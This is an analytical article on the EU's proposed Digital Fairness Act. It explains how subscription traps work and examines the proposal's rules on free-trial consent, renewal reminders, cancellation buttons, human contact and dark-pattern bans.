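# Subscription traps and online cancellation rules in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

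## How subscription traps work and how common they are

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a set of rules on how businesses may treat consumers. One of its targets is the subscription trap, a sales or cancellation design that leads people to pay for a subscription they did not knowingly choose or no longer want. Businesses would have to remind customers before a free trial becomes a paid contract and obtain their active agreement to pay (Nordqvist, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*, 2026). The DFA is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can both still change the text. Neither had taken a position by 12 November, when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog published *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

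The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets requirements that each state must write into its own law. The change would put one act in place of 27 national versions and leave countries less room to interpret the same rule differently. The gain is limited because the UCPD already set a single standard that member states had to match. The rules on ending a subscription vary much more, since they belong largely to national contract law, and countries such as Germany and France have written their own.

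### A subscription from sign-up to cancellation

Suppose an online video service offers a 14-day free trial and takes the customer's card details on day one. On day 15 it charges €120 for a year, and when the year ends it automatically renews the subscription and charges another €120. Someone who signs up, watches one film and forgets about the subscription has paid €240 by day 380. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists streaming services among the businesses the DFA would cover.

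Those terms become a trap when the website's design keeps customers from understanding them or from cancelling. They are not a trap in themselves, since a customer who understood them and likes the service gets uninterrupted viewing at a price they agreed to.

A subscription trap can start before the customer reaches the service. ECC-Net (2026), the network of European Consumer Centres that handles consumer complaints across the EU, describes social media offers that redirect people to unofficial, short-lived websites, where it is hard to trace the seller or gather evidence. Its caseworkers also find subscription traps at major companies. At a video service, the trap might be a sign-up page with "free" in large letters and the €120 charge in small print below the button.

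Once a free trial has the customer's card details, the customer has to act to avoid paying rather than to start paying. Traders (EU consumer law's term for businesses dealing with consumers) defend asking for these details as a guard against abuse, for instance by bots that open repeated trials to copy content. The law firm Freshfields, which relays that defence, adds that traders might offer fewer trials if they lost this protection. ECC-Net thinks a proposal by Finland's Consumer Ombudsman deserves consideration. Under it, customers would give no payment details during a free trial, and a paid contract would begin only once they actively supplied them. The worry about bots is a reason to check who is signing up, but a much weaker reason to charge the card without further notice when the trial ends.

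On day 15 the free trial becomes a paid contract, a step called free-trial conversion. The video service's conversion is silent, meaning that the service treats the customer's inaction as agreement. Some customers will have decided to stay, some will have meant to cancel but lost track of the date, and a few may never have understood that a paid contract was coming. They all look the same to the trader, and each pays €120.

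The first charge appears on the customer's bank statement, but only after the money has gone. Smaller charges are easier to overlook, so at €10 a month the same subscription could run for a long time before the customer noticed. In a variant that Freshfields describes as a "loyalty trap", the customer knowingly accepts a heavily discounted first period and then faces a steep price rise.

A year later the subscription renews. The customer may not have opened the app in months, and economists have found in experiments that people tend to leave existing arrangements in place. Current EU law requires the service to explain the renewal terms before the sale, but no EU-wide rule specifically requires it to send a reminder when renewal is due. Some member states do have such rules, though ECC-Net reports that traders selling across borders frequently overlook them.

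The final obstacle is cancellation, which some websites make difficult even after the customer has decided to leave. ECC-Net's cases include cancellation links that take many clicks to find, repeated confirmation screens, emotionally loaded messages, and misleading button hierarchies, where, for example, a bright button to keep the subscription sits beside a faint line of text to end it. These are dark patterns, interface designs that deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. ECC-Net notes that sign-up, by contrast, is typically quick. Delays can be expensive with an annual contract, because a customer who gives up just before the renewal deadline and tries again after it has already bought another year.

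### Withdrawal and cancellation

Withdrawal undoes a new contract, and under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 (CRD), a consumer who buys online generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. Cancellation, which lawyers also call termination, ends an existing subscription going forward. A customer of the video service who cancels in month five avoids the next €120 charge but, under an ordinary annual contract, does not get the first €120 back.

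The distinction matters most to people on free trials. According to Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, the 14-day withdrawal period begins when the contract does, even if the contract opens with a free trial, and the customer gets only one chance to withdraw. On that reading, the withdrawal period runs during the video service's trial and ends at about the time the customer is first charged. ECC-Net considers the law ambiguous here and wants the period to begin with the first charge.

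Consumers can waive the right of withdrawal for digital content, and Inside Privacy describes such waivers as common in streaming and gaming. According to ECC-Net, many subscription traps depend on this waiver. The trader gives immediate access to a customer area or some standard documents to download, then argues that the consumer consented to losing the right. In several cases, ECC-Net found that this consent was questionable or poorly documented.

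### What the Commission's Fitness Check found

The most widely cited figures on subscription traps come from the Commission's Fitness Check, an evaluation of how well three consumer laws were working: the UCPD, the CRD and the 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive. The Commission launched the evaluation, which covers 2017 to 2023, in May 2022 and published it on 3 October 2024. Its evidence included a consumer survey and a public consultation open to anyone with an interest.

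Digital subscriptions are common. Freshfields reports that 51% of consumer survey respondents had bought, used, renewed or cancelled one in the preceding year, and that 33% had started a free trial. Inside Privacy cites another Fitness Check finding, that the subscription economy had tripled since 2017.

People reported problems at every stage of a subscription. The two law firms' accounts do not always distinguish survey answers from consultation answers, so some of the attributions below are inferred.

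| Step | What people reported | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | Had to give payment details first | 90% | Consultation |
| Free trial | Trial often became a paid subscription | 29% | Survey |
| First charges | Unexpected price rise after a promotional period | 40% | Probably consultation |
| Renewal | Inactive subscription renewed without a reminder | 62% | Consultation |
| Renewal | Paid for extra months without intending to | 44% | Probably consultation |
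| Cancellation | Some technical difficulty in cancelling | 69% | Probably consultation |
| Cancellation | Website or app design made it very difficult | 40% | Survey |
| Cancellation | No confirmation that the contract had ended | 54% | Unclear |

The 62% and the 90% are poor guides to how often these things happen to consumers in general. People who have lost money to a forgotten subscription have more reason than others to answer a consultation about it, and the questions can narrow the group further. In the Commission's later *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act*, 1,576 respondents selected the dark patterns that concerned them, but the Commission put this question only to people who already thought the EU should act.

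The survey suits that purpose better, and two of its results, the 40% and the 29%, appear in the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Digital Fairness Fitness Check* (2024). But neither that document nor the Fitness Check's executive summary gives the survey's sample size, and the 29% is hard to interpret. The Commission says these people often had a free trial automatically extended into a paid subscription. Both law firms add that this happened without the consumer realising, which is what makes it a trap. It is also unclear whether the 29% refers to all respondents or only to the third who had recently started a trial, in which case it comes to roughly one in ten of everyone surveyed.

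Freshfields would discount the figures further, calling them mainly opinion-based data of limited quality and arguing that a consumer who finds a process "difficult" may simply lack experience with technology. The criticism of the data is fair, and the Commission itself warned about the limits and uncertainties of its evidence. The argument about inexperience is less convincing, because if someone who struggles with technology managed to subscribe, the trader can build a process they are able to use.

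A newer survey has a stronger sample but measures subscription traps less directly. The polling company Ipsos questioned 25,653 people across all 27 member states for the Commission in 2024, according to Ipsos' *The Digital Fairness Act* (2025). Tresignie, in *The Digital Fairness Act*, reports that 29% of those who shopped online had come across "free" products with hidden charges in the past 12 months. This matches the Fitness Check's 29% only by coincidence, because the Ipsos figure counts everyone who encountered such an offer, whether or not they fell for it, and the offer need not have involved a subscription.

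Nobody seems to have estimated separately how much subscription traps cost consumers. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check* (2024) gives what it calls a conservative estimate of €7.9 billion a year in consumer losses, or about €18 per EU resident, with the heaviest losses among younger people. That estimate covers every kind of problem consumers have online. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. The two figures cannot be measuring the same thing, since the harm the Act could prevent is greater than the earlier estimate of total harm, and neither shows how much the subscription rules alone would save.

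### What inspections of websites add

Surveys depend on what people remember and how they judge it. Researchers and authorities can also visit websites and record what they find. Consumer authorities call this a sweep when they check many sites at once. The Commission's 2022 study of dark patterns examined websites and apps directly and found at least one dark pattern on 97% of those most popular with EU consumers. Difficult cancellation was among the most common types, along with hidden information and repeated requests.

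The 97% figure, often cited in arguments about subscriptions, comes from a study of popular websites and apps of all kinds, so it is not a rate for businesses that sell subscriptions. It also counts any site with at least one dark pattern, so a nagging pop-up counts as much as a hidden cancellation page. The study does show that some mainstream services obstruct cancellation, which is consistent with ECC-Net's casework.

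In an unofficial sweep that covered only cancellation, the Australian consumer research centre CPRC (2024) reviewed the processes of a range of businesses. It chose some because readers of the consumer magazine CHOICE had complained about them and found others in its own audit. Given this selection, it presented its examples as a snapshot, not a measure of how common the obstacles are. It also checked whether large platforms had extended to Australians the cancellation processes that European rules require of them, and found that they had not.

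## Free trials and renewal notices in the Digital Fairness Act

Nordqvist reports that Article 20 of the proposal would require a reminder and the customer's active acceptance for free trials. A later article on automatic renewal would require the trader only to send a reminder, and the subscription would then continue unless the customer cancelled it.

For the video service with the 14-day trial and the €120 annual charge, this means a trial customer who took no action would owe nothing on day 15, but a paying customer would still owe another €120 if they took no action at the end of the year.

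### Article 20: agreeing again at the end of the trial

Traders who run free trials can argue that customers already agreed to pay when they accepted, on day one, terms that mentioned a charge on day 15. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at Osnabrück, writes in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that under Article 20 of the proposal, a paid contract would come into being only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at the end of the trial. Ticking a box on day one would then not be enough, however clearly the sign-up page explained the price.

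If the customer stays silent, there would be no paid contract, and so nothing to pay or cancel. Four months before the proposal, ECC-Net had suggested exploring the same arrangement, in which a trial expires with no payment due unless the customer confirms.

The rule would also help people who never knew they were on a trial. *EU plant Digital Fairness Act* (Bergmann, 2026) mentions American reports that Apple shop staff had signed customers up for trial subscriptions without their agreement. Under Article 20, such a trial would end and the customer would pay nothing.

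The consequences are less clear if the trader gets the customer's confirmation but never sends the reminder. Bergmann makes both the reminder and the confirmation conditions of the paid contract, while Busch makes only the confirmation a condition. The difference usually would not matter, because asking for confirmation at the end of a trial more or less reminds the customer anyway. It could matter if the video service asked in a pop-up on day two, while the customer was halfway through a film. Busch's version would rule that out as too early, though he does not define how close to the end of the trial the confirmation has to be.

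Nordqvist, Bergmann and Busch do not give the number of days' notice, the channel the trader must use or the wording the reminder must contain. The article itself may specify all of these. For free trials the gap is not very worrying, because the trial becomes a paid subscription only if the customer agrees. If the video service sends a vague email that lands in a spam folder, it loses a sale and the customer is not charged. Traders would therefore want the reminder to be clear and well timed even if the law left the details to them.

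They might also want it to be pushy, but the Act's list of banned dark patterns would limit this. MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business*, a summary from a maker of website-management software, lists a ban on presenting refusal as the wrong choice, so the video service could not label its decline button "No thanks, I like being bored". It also could not keep asking someone who had already refused. The summary also lists a ban on showing the price, or the contract's length and automatic renewal, less prominently than other important information in an offer. This clearly covers the sign-up page and probably the screen asking for consent, since that screen also offers something for a price.

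Under the European Commission's proposal, these rules would bind any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. An American streaming company with customers in Spain would have to follow the same rule as a Spanish one. It is less clear whether Article 20 covers trials that people take up offline, for example with a magazine coupon. The Act as a whole also covers offline selling, but Nordqvist and Busch do not discuss whether this article does.

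Under the EU Court of Justice's Sofatutor judgment, customers normally get the 14-day right of withdrawal only once. If a customer's consent at the end of a free trial creates a new contract, a new withdrawal period might start, but none of the three commentators addresses this.

### Trials that cost one euro

Busch approves of the rule but warns that it would leave a gap in protection if Parliament and the Council don't change the text. The rule applies only to free trials, so it would not cover a trial for which the trader charges a symbolic amount, such as €1. He wanted it to cover these trials too.

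This looks like a serious problem. The video service could charge €1 for the first 14 days, change nothing else, and again take €120 on day 15 from customers who had forgotten. Traders already use such offers. ECC-Net's description of subscription traps covers low-cost introductory offers as well as free trials, and news publishers, in their submission to the Commission, treat free and discounted trials as the same marketing tool.

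Limiting the rule to free trials has some advantages. Anyone can tell whether a trial is free, while a "symbolic" price needs a definition. A customer who pays €1 also knows they are paying, which may make the later charge less of a surprise. And a rule that covered every discounted first period would apply to a newspaper that sells six months at half price, where the customer has clearly decided to buy. But a legislator could include €1 trials without covering the newspaper's offer by setting a limit, for instance by covering any trial that costs less than some small share of the full price.

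The renewal article might partly close the gap. If the increase from €1 to €120 counts as an automatic renewal, the customer would get a warning before day 15. Busch does not raise this possibility, and even with a warning, silence would still count as agreement.

### The reminder before automatic renewal

According to Bergmann, a notice would be due before every automatic renewal. The introduction to the comments by Busch and colleagues lists automatic renewals among the subjects of the Act's transparency duties, which is consistent with a notice requirement. Some press coverage of the European Commission's announcement referred to a ban on unwanted automatic renewals. That seems imprecise, since Nordqvist and Bergmann both describe a reminder and neither mentions a ban.

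The rule would bind the same traders as Article 20, but it is less clear which contracts it would cover. It would clearly apply to an annual subscription that rolls over for a second year. If a €10 monthly subscription legally renews each month, "every automatic renewal" would mean a monthly notice, which many customers would soon stop reading. Other monthly subscriptions have no end date, so the trader keeps billing without any renewal, and the rule might not cover them. Nordqvist and Bergmann do not explain how the article treats either type of monthly subscription.

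They also leave out the number of days, the channel and the required content, and these details matter much more for renewal notices than for free trials. If a renewal notice fails to reach the customer, the trader collects €120. An honest trader may still send a good notice, but traders now have an incentive to send one that customers will miss.

French, Italian and Californian law all fix when the renewal notice must go out. A notice sent two months ahead gives customers time to think, but they may forget it. One sent the day before is useless if the contract demands a month's notice of cancellation, so a workable rule would have to get the reminder to the customer before the last day for cancelling, not just before the renewal date. The channel also matters, because someone who has not opened a video app for eight months will not see a message inside it. The customer needs the notice to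 give at least the date, the price and a way to cancel, but neither Nordqvist nor Bergmann reports whether the article requires all three.

A trader that sends no notice would break the law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 5(4)(c) would make a breach of any duty in the Act's new digital fairness chapter unfair in itself. Both subscription articles appear to belong to that chapter. If they do, an authority would not need to prove that the missing notice changed anyone's decision.

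That leaves open what happens to the customer's second €120. The law could treat the renewal as void, let the customer leave early without penalty, as Italian law does, or leave the contract standing and rely on fines. Neither the blog's account nor Nordqvist's and Bergmann's shows which of these the Commission chose, if any. This is probably the most important detail in the article for someone who has just found the charge on a bank statement.

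### Why a trial would need a yes and a renewal only a warning

The difference makes sense given what the customer has already decided. At the end of a free trial, the customer has never paid for the service and has shown only that they were willing to try it for free. A trial lets them put off the decision about paying until they know what they are getting. At renewal, the customer has already made that decision once, under Article 20 if there was a trial, and has paid €120.

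Overlooking a message also has different consequences. If a trial ends because the customer missed a message, they lose access to something they have used for two weeks and can sign up again in a few minutes. If a running subscription ended the same way, they might lose stored files, a phone number or a price that the trader no longer offers. Requiring consent at every renewal would protect people who have forgotten a subscription, but it would inconvenience people who depend on one and sometimes cause them real trouble.

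This argument is weaker for some subscriptions than for others. If nobody in the household has opened a film service since spring, the customer would not miss it, and they decided to pay for it a year ago. In the Fitness Check consultation that Freshfields summarises, the complaint about renewals without a reminder concerned inactive subscriptions in particular. The Commission could have required the customer's agreement to renew only where they had not used the service for some months, which streaming companies can easily check. A warning is simpler, and it also applies to services where use is hard to measure.

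BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, prefers to limit consumers' losses after the renewal. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) and *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it calls for a right to cancel automatically renewing subscriptions at any time with one month's notice. If the video service's customer saw the second charge on day 400 and gave notice that day, the subscription would end around day 430, about 50 days into the second year. If the service refunded the unused part, the second year would cost roughly €16 instead of €120.

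Unlike a warning, a right like this works even for people who never read the reminder. It would cost traders more, because they could no longer count on a full second year of payments from each customer who renews. Nordqvist and Bergmann do not mention such a right in their accounts of the renewal rule.

### From day one to the second annual charge

On day one, the customer signs up and enters card details. Article 20, as Nordqvist and Busch describe it, would let the service ask for them. Before the trial ends, the service sends a reminder and asks whether the customer wants to pay €120 for a year. If the customer accepts, the service charges the card on day 15. Before day 380, it sends a second reminder, and it charges another €120 unless the customer cancels.

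The proposal's savings would depend on the kind of customer. The table compares the proposal with the current EU-wide rules, which don't require the video service to send a reminder at either point.

| What the customer does | Paid by day 380 now | Paid by day 380 under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the free trial and ignores every message | €240 | €0 |
| Accepts the paid plan and ignores the renewal reminder | €240 | €240 |
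| Accepts the paid plan, forgets about it, and cancels when a reminder comes | €240 | €120 |
| Pays €1 for the trial and ignores every message | €241 | €241 |

Article 20 provides most of the protection, and customers get it without doing anything. The renewal reminder helps only customers who read it and act on it in time. The last row shows the gap Busch describes. A trader could move a customer from the first row to the last by charging €1 for a trial that was free.

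### The dispute over payment details

Publishers objected to a rule of this kind before the Commission had proposed one. In its *Contribution to the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act*, News Media Europe, which represents more than 2,700 news brands in sixteen countries, defends taking payment details at the start of a trial. It makes the usual argument that card details guard against repeat trials and bots, and adds that they let readers move from the trial to a subscription without a break. It also says the details help publishers collect feedback from readers who decide not to subscribe, though an email address would be enough for that.

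Article 20 would leave most of this unchanged. A publisher could still use the card to check that a new reader had not already taken a trial. It could also keep the card on file, so that a reader who wanted to stay would only have to press a button. But it could no longer charge readers who did not respond.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what a trial is. News Media Europe holds that trials are "by definition, part of a broader paid agreement", so the reader's consent at the start of the trial covers the later charge. It accepts that this consent must be explicit and that the publisher must state the price and billing date clearly. It opposes any rule that separates the trial from the paid contract, as well as extra confirmation steps like the one Article 20 would introduce. The association also worries that too much legal detail will overwhelm readers, but this concern hardly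 applies to a single question at the end of a trial.

Under the publishers' view, a decision made before the trial counts as if it were made after, and readers who forget to cancel bear the whole cost. The view is coherent, and readers who understood the terms at the start and noted the date lose nothing by it. ECC-Net's position is that a truly free trial involves no payment yet, so there is no need for the reader's card.

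News Media Europe's strongest argument is its prediction that stricter rules would lead publishers to offer fewer free trials, so readers would have to pay before they could judge a newspaper. This is plausible, because some of the money that makes free trials worth offering comes from people who forget to cancel. Readers who always cancel on time could lose out, since their free weeks are partly funded by those who don't. The association criticises the Commission for relying on opinion-based data, but its own pages on subscriptions contain no figures for how many trials would disappear or how many readers would fail to confirm.

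Forgetfulness can also cost publishers income from readers who would have been happy to keep their newspaper. Some will miss the request, lose access and never get round to subscribing again, so the publisher loses money without protecting anyone from an unwanted subscription. This objection is fair, but a publisher can invite these readers back, while a reader who has paid for an unwanted year has much less power to get a refund.

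When the European Commission presented the proposal, the two main associations of German newspaper and magazine publishers, BDZV and MVFP, called it a "dangerous restriction" of the digital press's business models. They complained about new information duties and bans on successful subscription designs. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, welcomed the idea of uniform rules but expected more bureaucracy and little extra protection. It wanted authorities to enforce existing rules more consistently, especially against sellers from outside the EU. News Media Europe had also asked for enforcement first.

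Better enforcement would help against the short-lived websites in ECC-Net's cases. But current EU law allows a trader to turn a free trial into a paid subscription without a reminder if the trader properly explained this at sign-up, so preventing those charges would require a new rule.

Article 20 probably protects consumers well enough when traders obey the law, even without the Finnish Consumer Ombudsman's idea of free trials that require no payment details. But a dishonest trader that holds a card number can charge it without the customer's consent, and the customer then has to try to get the money back. A trader that never had the number could not take the payment. Without card numbers, traders would have a weaker check on repeat trials and would need another one, such as a phone number.

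ECC-Net also proposes a remedy for cases where the trader has the customer's card details. The law would presume that the customer had not validly consented unless the trader could document consent. ECC-Net expects that this would give people the confidence to refuse a direct debit. BEUC also wants businesses to have to prove compliance once a consumer has pointed to possible misconduct. Article 20 would make such a rule easier to apply, because the trader would need a record of one act, the customer's agreement at the end of the trial. Nordqvist expects businesses to start tracking who confirms even without such a rule, to measure how well their trials work.

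## Cancelling online under the Digital Fairness Act

A renewal reminder saves the video service's customer €120 only if they can then cancel in time. Nordqvist notes that the proposal covers ways of ending contracts in separate articles, after Article 20. The proposal includes a cancellation button and a right to reach a human. Article 10 adds a general ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces, which would cover designs that delay people trying to cancel.

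### The termination button

On the day the European Commission presented the proposal, the technology news site The Next Web reported that every online subscription would get a termination button. Subscribers would have to be able to cancel online "in a few clicks". A video service could still accept cancellations by phone but could no longer require a call.

The Next Web gives no exact number of clicks. ECC-Net had asked for a maximum of two to three, close to the three-click rule in France. Any limit also needs a method of counting, because it is not obvious whether typing a password or choosing a reason for leaving from a list counts as a step. The starting point matters even more, because if the count begins at the cancellation button, a video service could put that button four menus deep and still comply.

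Neither The Next Web nor Nordqvist explains where the button would have to appear. Someone who has forgotten their password could use a link at the foot of every page, but not a button inside the account settings. ECC-Net wanted a mechanism like the EU's withdrawal button, which traders must provide for the 14-day right of withdrawal, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. Traders could reuse much of what they have built for it. But two similar buttons could confuse people, so the labels would have to make clear that withdrawing can bring a refund if the customer has not waived the right, while cancelling might only stop the next renewal.

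It is also unclear whether traders would have to confirm cancellations, since neither account of the button mentions a confirmation email. The lack of confirmation was a common complaint in the Fitness Check. Without confirmation, a customer who finds a new charge a month later has little proof that they cancelled, and the trader can say the customer gave up before the last screen. An email stating when the customer cancelled and when the contract ends would settle most of these disputes.

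The cancellation button would probably not change when a contract ends. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum limits the Act's rules on contract fairness to matters that "qualify as B2C commercial practices", meaning the conduct of businesses towards consumers. Minimum terms and notice periods belong mostly to national contract law. On that reading, a customer who cancelled an annual subscription in month five would still have no right to a refund for the remaining months. It is unclear whether the service could cut off their access at once. If it could, customers would have a reason to put off cancelling until the last week, when they are most likely to forget.

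It is unclear whether "every online subscription" includes contracts signed on paper but used online, such as that of a gym member who signed a form at the front desk and now books classes through the gym's app. The Act also covers offline selling, but that does not settle whether this member would get a cancellation button. The fairest answer might depend on whether the trader already lets customers manage the contract online, since adding a button would then cost little.

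When someone subscribes to the video service through a phone's app store, the store often collects the payments, and the service may be unable to stop them. A button in the video app could send the customer to the store's own cancellation page, but that adds steps. The law could instead make the store responsible for the button. The Next Web and Nordqvist do not discuss who would have to provide it. If this is left unclear, the service and the store could each send the customer to the other.

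### Human contact when customer service is a chatbot

The Next Web reports that the proposal would also give consumers a right to reach a human. Before the Commission published its text, the law firm CMS described the push for this right as a response to opaque automated customer relations.

If the video service answers all questions with a chatbot, it could presumably keep the chatbot but would have to offer a person as well. Most people who want to cancel would never need that person if the button works. The right to reach a person matters when the button fails, for example because someone has lost access to the email address on the account or wants to end a dead parent's subscription. A chatbot that responds to the word "cancel" with a link to the login page would not help either of them.

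The right's usefulness depends on details that neither The Next Web nor CMS gives, such as whether traders can reply by email within two days or must staff a phone line, and whether the employee can actually end the contract. The chatbot might also be allowed to respond first. That seems reasonable if it hands the customer over on request, but much less so if the customer has to answer a long series of questions first.

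Article 29 might also limit that kind of obstruction. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an outright ban on conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's digital fairness chapter. If that chapter includes the right to human contact and the termination button requirement, a chatbot designed never to transfer consumers to a person would probably break Article 29, as would a termination button that the trader had made nearly invisible.

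Human contact can also make leaving harder. An employee whose job is to keep customers may be more persistent than any web page, and some people will find it harder to refuse a person. Since customers must be able to cancel online, the video service could not require a conversation, for example by responding to the button with a message that an adviser will call. Customers could still ask to speak to someone.

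The Portuguese consumer organisation DECO (2025) asked for human review and supervision of contracts that consumers conclude with AI systems, and for an understandable explanation of automated decisions. These requests go beyond a right to human contact. If the video service's software refused to refund a second €120, an employee the customer contacted might only repeat the refusal, whereas a right to review would require someone to reconsider it.

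### Article 10 and the blacklist

Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also quotes a broader final part covering interfaces likely to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Because the test is what a design is likely to do, an authority would not have to find a customer who was actually misled. The wording also does not require that the trader meant to mislead anyone.

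The blog traces this wording to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. Article 25 applies only to online platforms. A service that streams films it has licensed is probably not a platform in that sense, because platforms publish material that their users supply. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. According to the blog, it would also absorb a separate rule on interfaces for financial services sold at a distance, so the same test would apply to an insurer's cancellation page and a film service's.

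Part III of Annex I adds a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. An authority need not show that a blacklisted design was likely to influence anyone, and it can still try to prove that a design not on the list breaches the general ban. MainWP paraphrases ten entries, several of which matter for subscriptions, but the official wording could change the outcome in close cases.

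One entry would stop traders from making the process of refusing, withdrawing or changing a choice disproportionately long or complicated compared with what is reasonably necessary. MainWP gives the example of a service that takes sign-ups online but makes customers phone or visit an office to cancel. The entry would set a different standard from the Commission's guidance on the current directive, under which, Freshfields reports, unsubscribing should be as easy as subscribing.

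The new comparison would help customers whose sign-up was laborious, since a trader could no longer justify a long cancellation form by pointing to an equally long sign-up form. It would help less where sign-up took a single tap, because the trader could argue that ending a contract safely takes more than that. The word "disproportionately" also gives traders leeway, as one unnecessary screen may not break the rule.

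Another entry bans persistent requests to make or change a choice that the consumer has already made. It is unclear how many requests count as persistent, and when a cancelling customer has made their choice. The video service could say that the customer chooses only on the final screen, and that everything before it is part of the decision. The customer would reply, more plausibly, that they chose when they pressed a button marked "Cancel subscription".

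The entry on shaming covers cancellation as well as the sale because, in MainWP's paraphrase, traders could not present declining "to continue the supply of a product" as the wrong choice. A plain statement that the customer will lose their saved list of films would probably remain lawful if true, because people need to know what they are giving up.

The entry on how prominently traders show the price, the contract's length and automatic renewal applies only to invitations to purchase, which are offers with enough detail for a consumer to buy. It would therefore cover the sign-up page and a discount offered during cancellation, but not a cancellation page that offers nothing for sale. If the video service hid the contract's end date in pale grey text on such a page, an authority would have to rely on the general ban.

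MainWP also lists misleading or ambiguous wording, and designs that falsely suggest the prominently displayed option is the only one. Both could be used against pages that make cancelling difficult. A page with a large button to keep the subscription and a cancellation link that looks like ordinary text would come close to the second practice.

### A cancellation in seven clicks

Suppose the video service's customer presses "Cancel subscription" on the home page. They have to log in, which takes another click. They must then choose a reason for leaving in a survey and press "Next". They decline an offer of a year at half price, then an offer to pause the subscription for two months, and confirm. Cancelling takes seven clicks and a password. Large companies have used long flows like this, and Amazon simplified its Prime cancellation under pressure from EU authorities.

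Whether the blacklist would forbid a cancellation process depends heavily on how the service designs each screen. The table compares designs it would probably forbid with designs it would probably allow.

| Screen | Probably on the blacklist | Probably lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Customers who forget their password must phone to cancel | A password or a link sent by email |
| Survey | Twenty compulsory questions | One question with a visible "Skip" button |
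| Half-price offer | "€5 a month" in large type, the 12-month term in small print | Price, length and renewal terms equally prominent, with a neutral "No thanks" |
| Pause offer | Reappears each time the customer declines | Appears once, after the cancellation has taken effect |
| Final confirmation | "Cancel" keeps the subscription and "Continue" ends it | "End my subscription", with the end date |

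The customer's actual flow falls between these columns. The login screen is the easiest to defend, because the service has to know whose contract to end and should not let a stranger end it. But a link sent by email could also confirm the customer's identity, and it would work for customers who have forgotten their password. Requiring a customer to log in again five minutes after they last did so would be hard to justify.

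A compulsory survey does nothing to end the contract, and a service with good reasons to want the answers could ask for them afterwards. However, the blacklist entry covers only disproportionate steps, not every unnecessary one. A single question that takes five seconds might therefore be lawful, but a box that requires the consumer to type fifty characters probably would not be.

The half-price offer is the most debatable screen. It would cut the price for the year from €120 to €60, and some people who cancel because of the price would be glad to hear of it. Declining takes one click, and a single offer is hard to call persistent in the ordinary sense. But the customer has already asked to leave and must refuse the offer before they can. A single honest offer would probably be lawful, unless the termination article contains a stricter rule. The service could remove most of the doubt by putting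 the offer on the final confirmation page, where the customer could ignore it.

The pause offer is harder to defend because the service has then asked the customer twice to reverse the same decision. The service might argue that a discount and a pause are different proposals, each made only once. It is uncertain whether two such requests are "persistent", but a third would considerably strengthen the case against the trader. If payments restart automatically after the pause, showing the restart date less prominently than the word "free" would be another problem.

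The final confirmation is useful because people press buttons by mistake and may lose saved films or a low price. One neutral question is a reasonable safeguard, but it becomes suspect if the button to stay is bright and the button to leave is barely visible, even when the wording is fair.

An authority could judge these screens together, so a service that could defend each one separately might still lose on the total. Starting the cancellation, logging in and confirming take three of the seven clicks. The other four serve the survey and the offers, making the process more than twice as long as it needs to be. Dropping the survey and the pause would leave four clicks, which a court could reasonably accept as "a few", although that would still exceed ECC-Net's limit if every click counted.

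### Disagreements over the drafting

Before the Commission published the proposal, Freshfields complained that traders could not tell what the existing standard required. The 2005 directive prohibits barriers to ending a contract, and the guidance says cancelling should be as easy as subscribing, but neither describes an acceptable process. The blacklist partly addresses this complaint, since a trader can check whether a button shames the customer or whether small print hides a renewal. It is less clear about the survey or the single offer, where words such as "disproportionately" and "persistently" leave much for authorities and courts to interpret.

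A fixed number of clicks would be easier to follow and check than the general ban, but it would not replace the ban, since a trader can manipulate people effectively in three clicks with a confusing pair of buttons. The general ban alone would not be enough either, because a company with a long cancellation process can always argue that it needs one more screen. Having both rules would reduce uncertainty for honest traders and make it harder for others to exploit that uncertainty.

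Industry groups had asked for restraint. CCIA Europe's *Navigating the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a technology industry association's response to the public consultation, calls the existing legal framework robust and prioritises enforcing and harmonising it. The app developers' association ACT (2026) argued that extra regulation brings costs and legal uncertainty with little benefit to consumers, and that the Act should add no new obligations where rules already exist.

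Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, agrees that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design. But she writes that the practices have spread anyway, and that making regulators prove unfairness through complex legal assessments has not worked well. She therefore welcomes a blacklist with clear boundaries. Her argument is convincing for practices such as repeated attempts to change a customer's mind, where the Act would mainly make a breach easier to prove.

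The industry argument for better enforcement is weaker still against the termination button. Freshfields points out that EU law requires a button for the 14-day right of withdrawal but not for other cancellations, so for those there is no EU button requirement to enforce. Uniform rules could also save work for traders who sell in several countries, but only if the Act replaces national requirements instead of adding to them.

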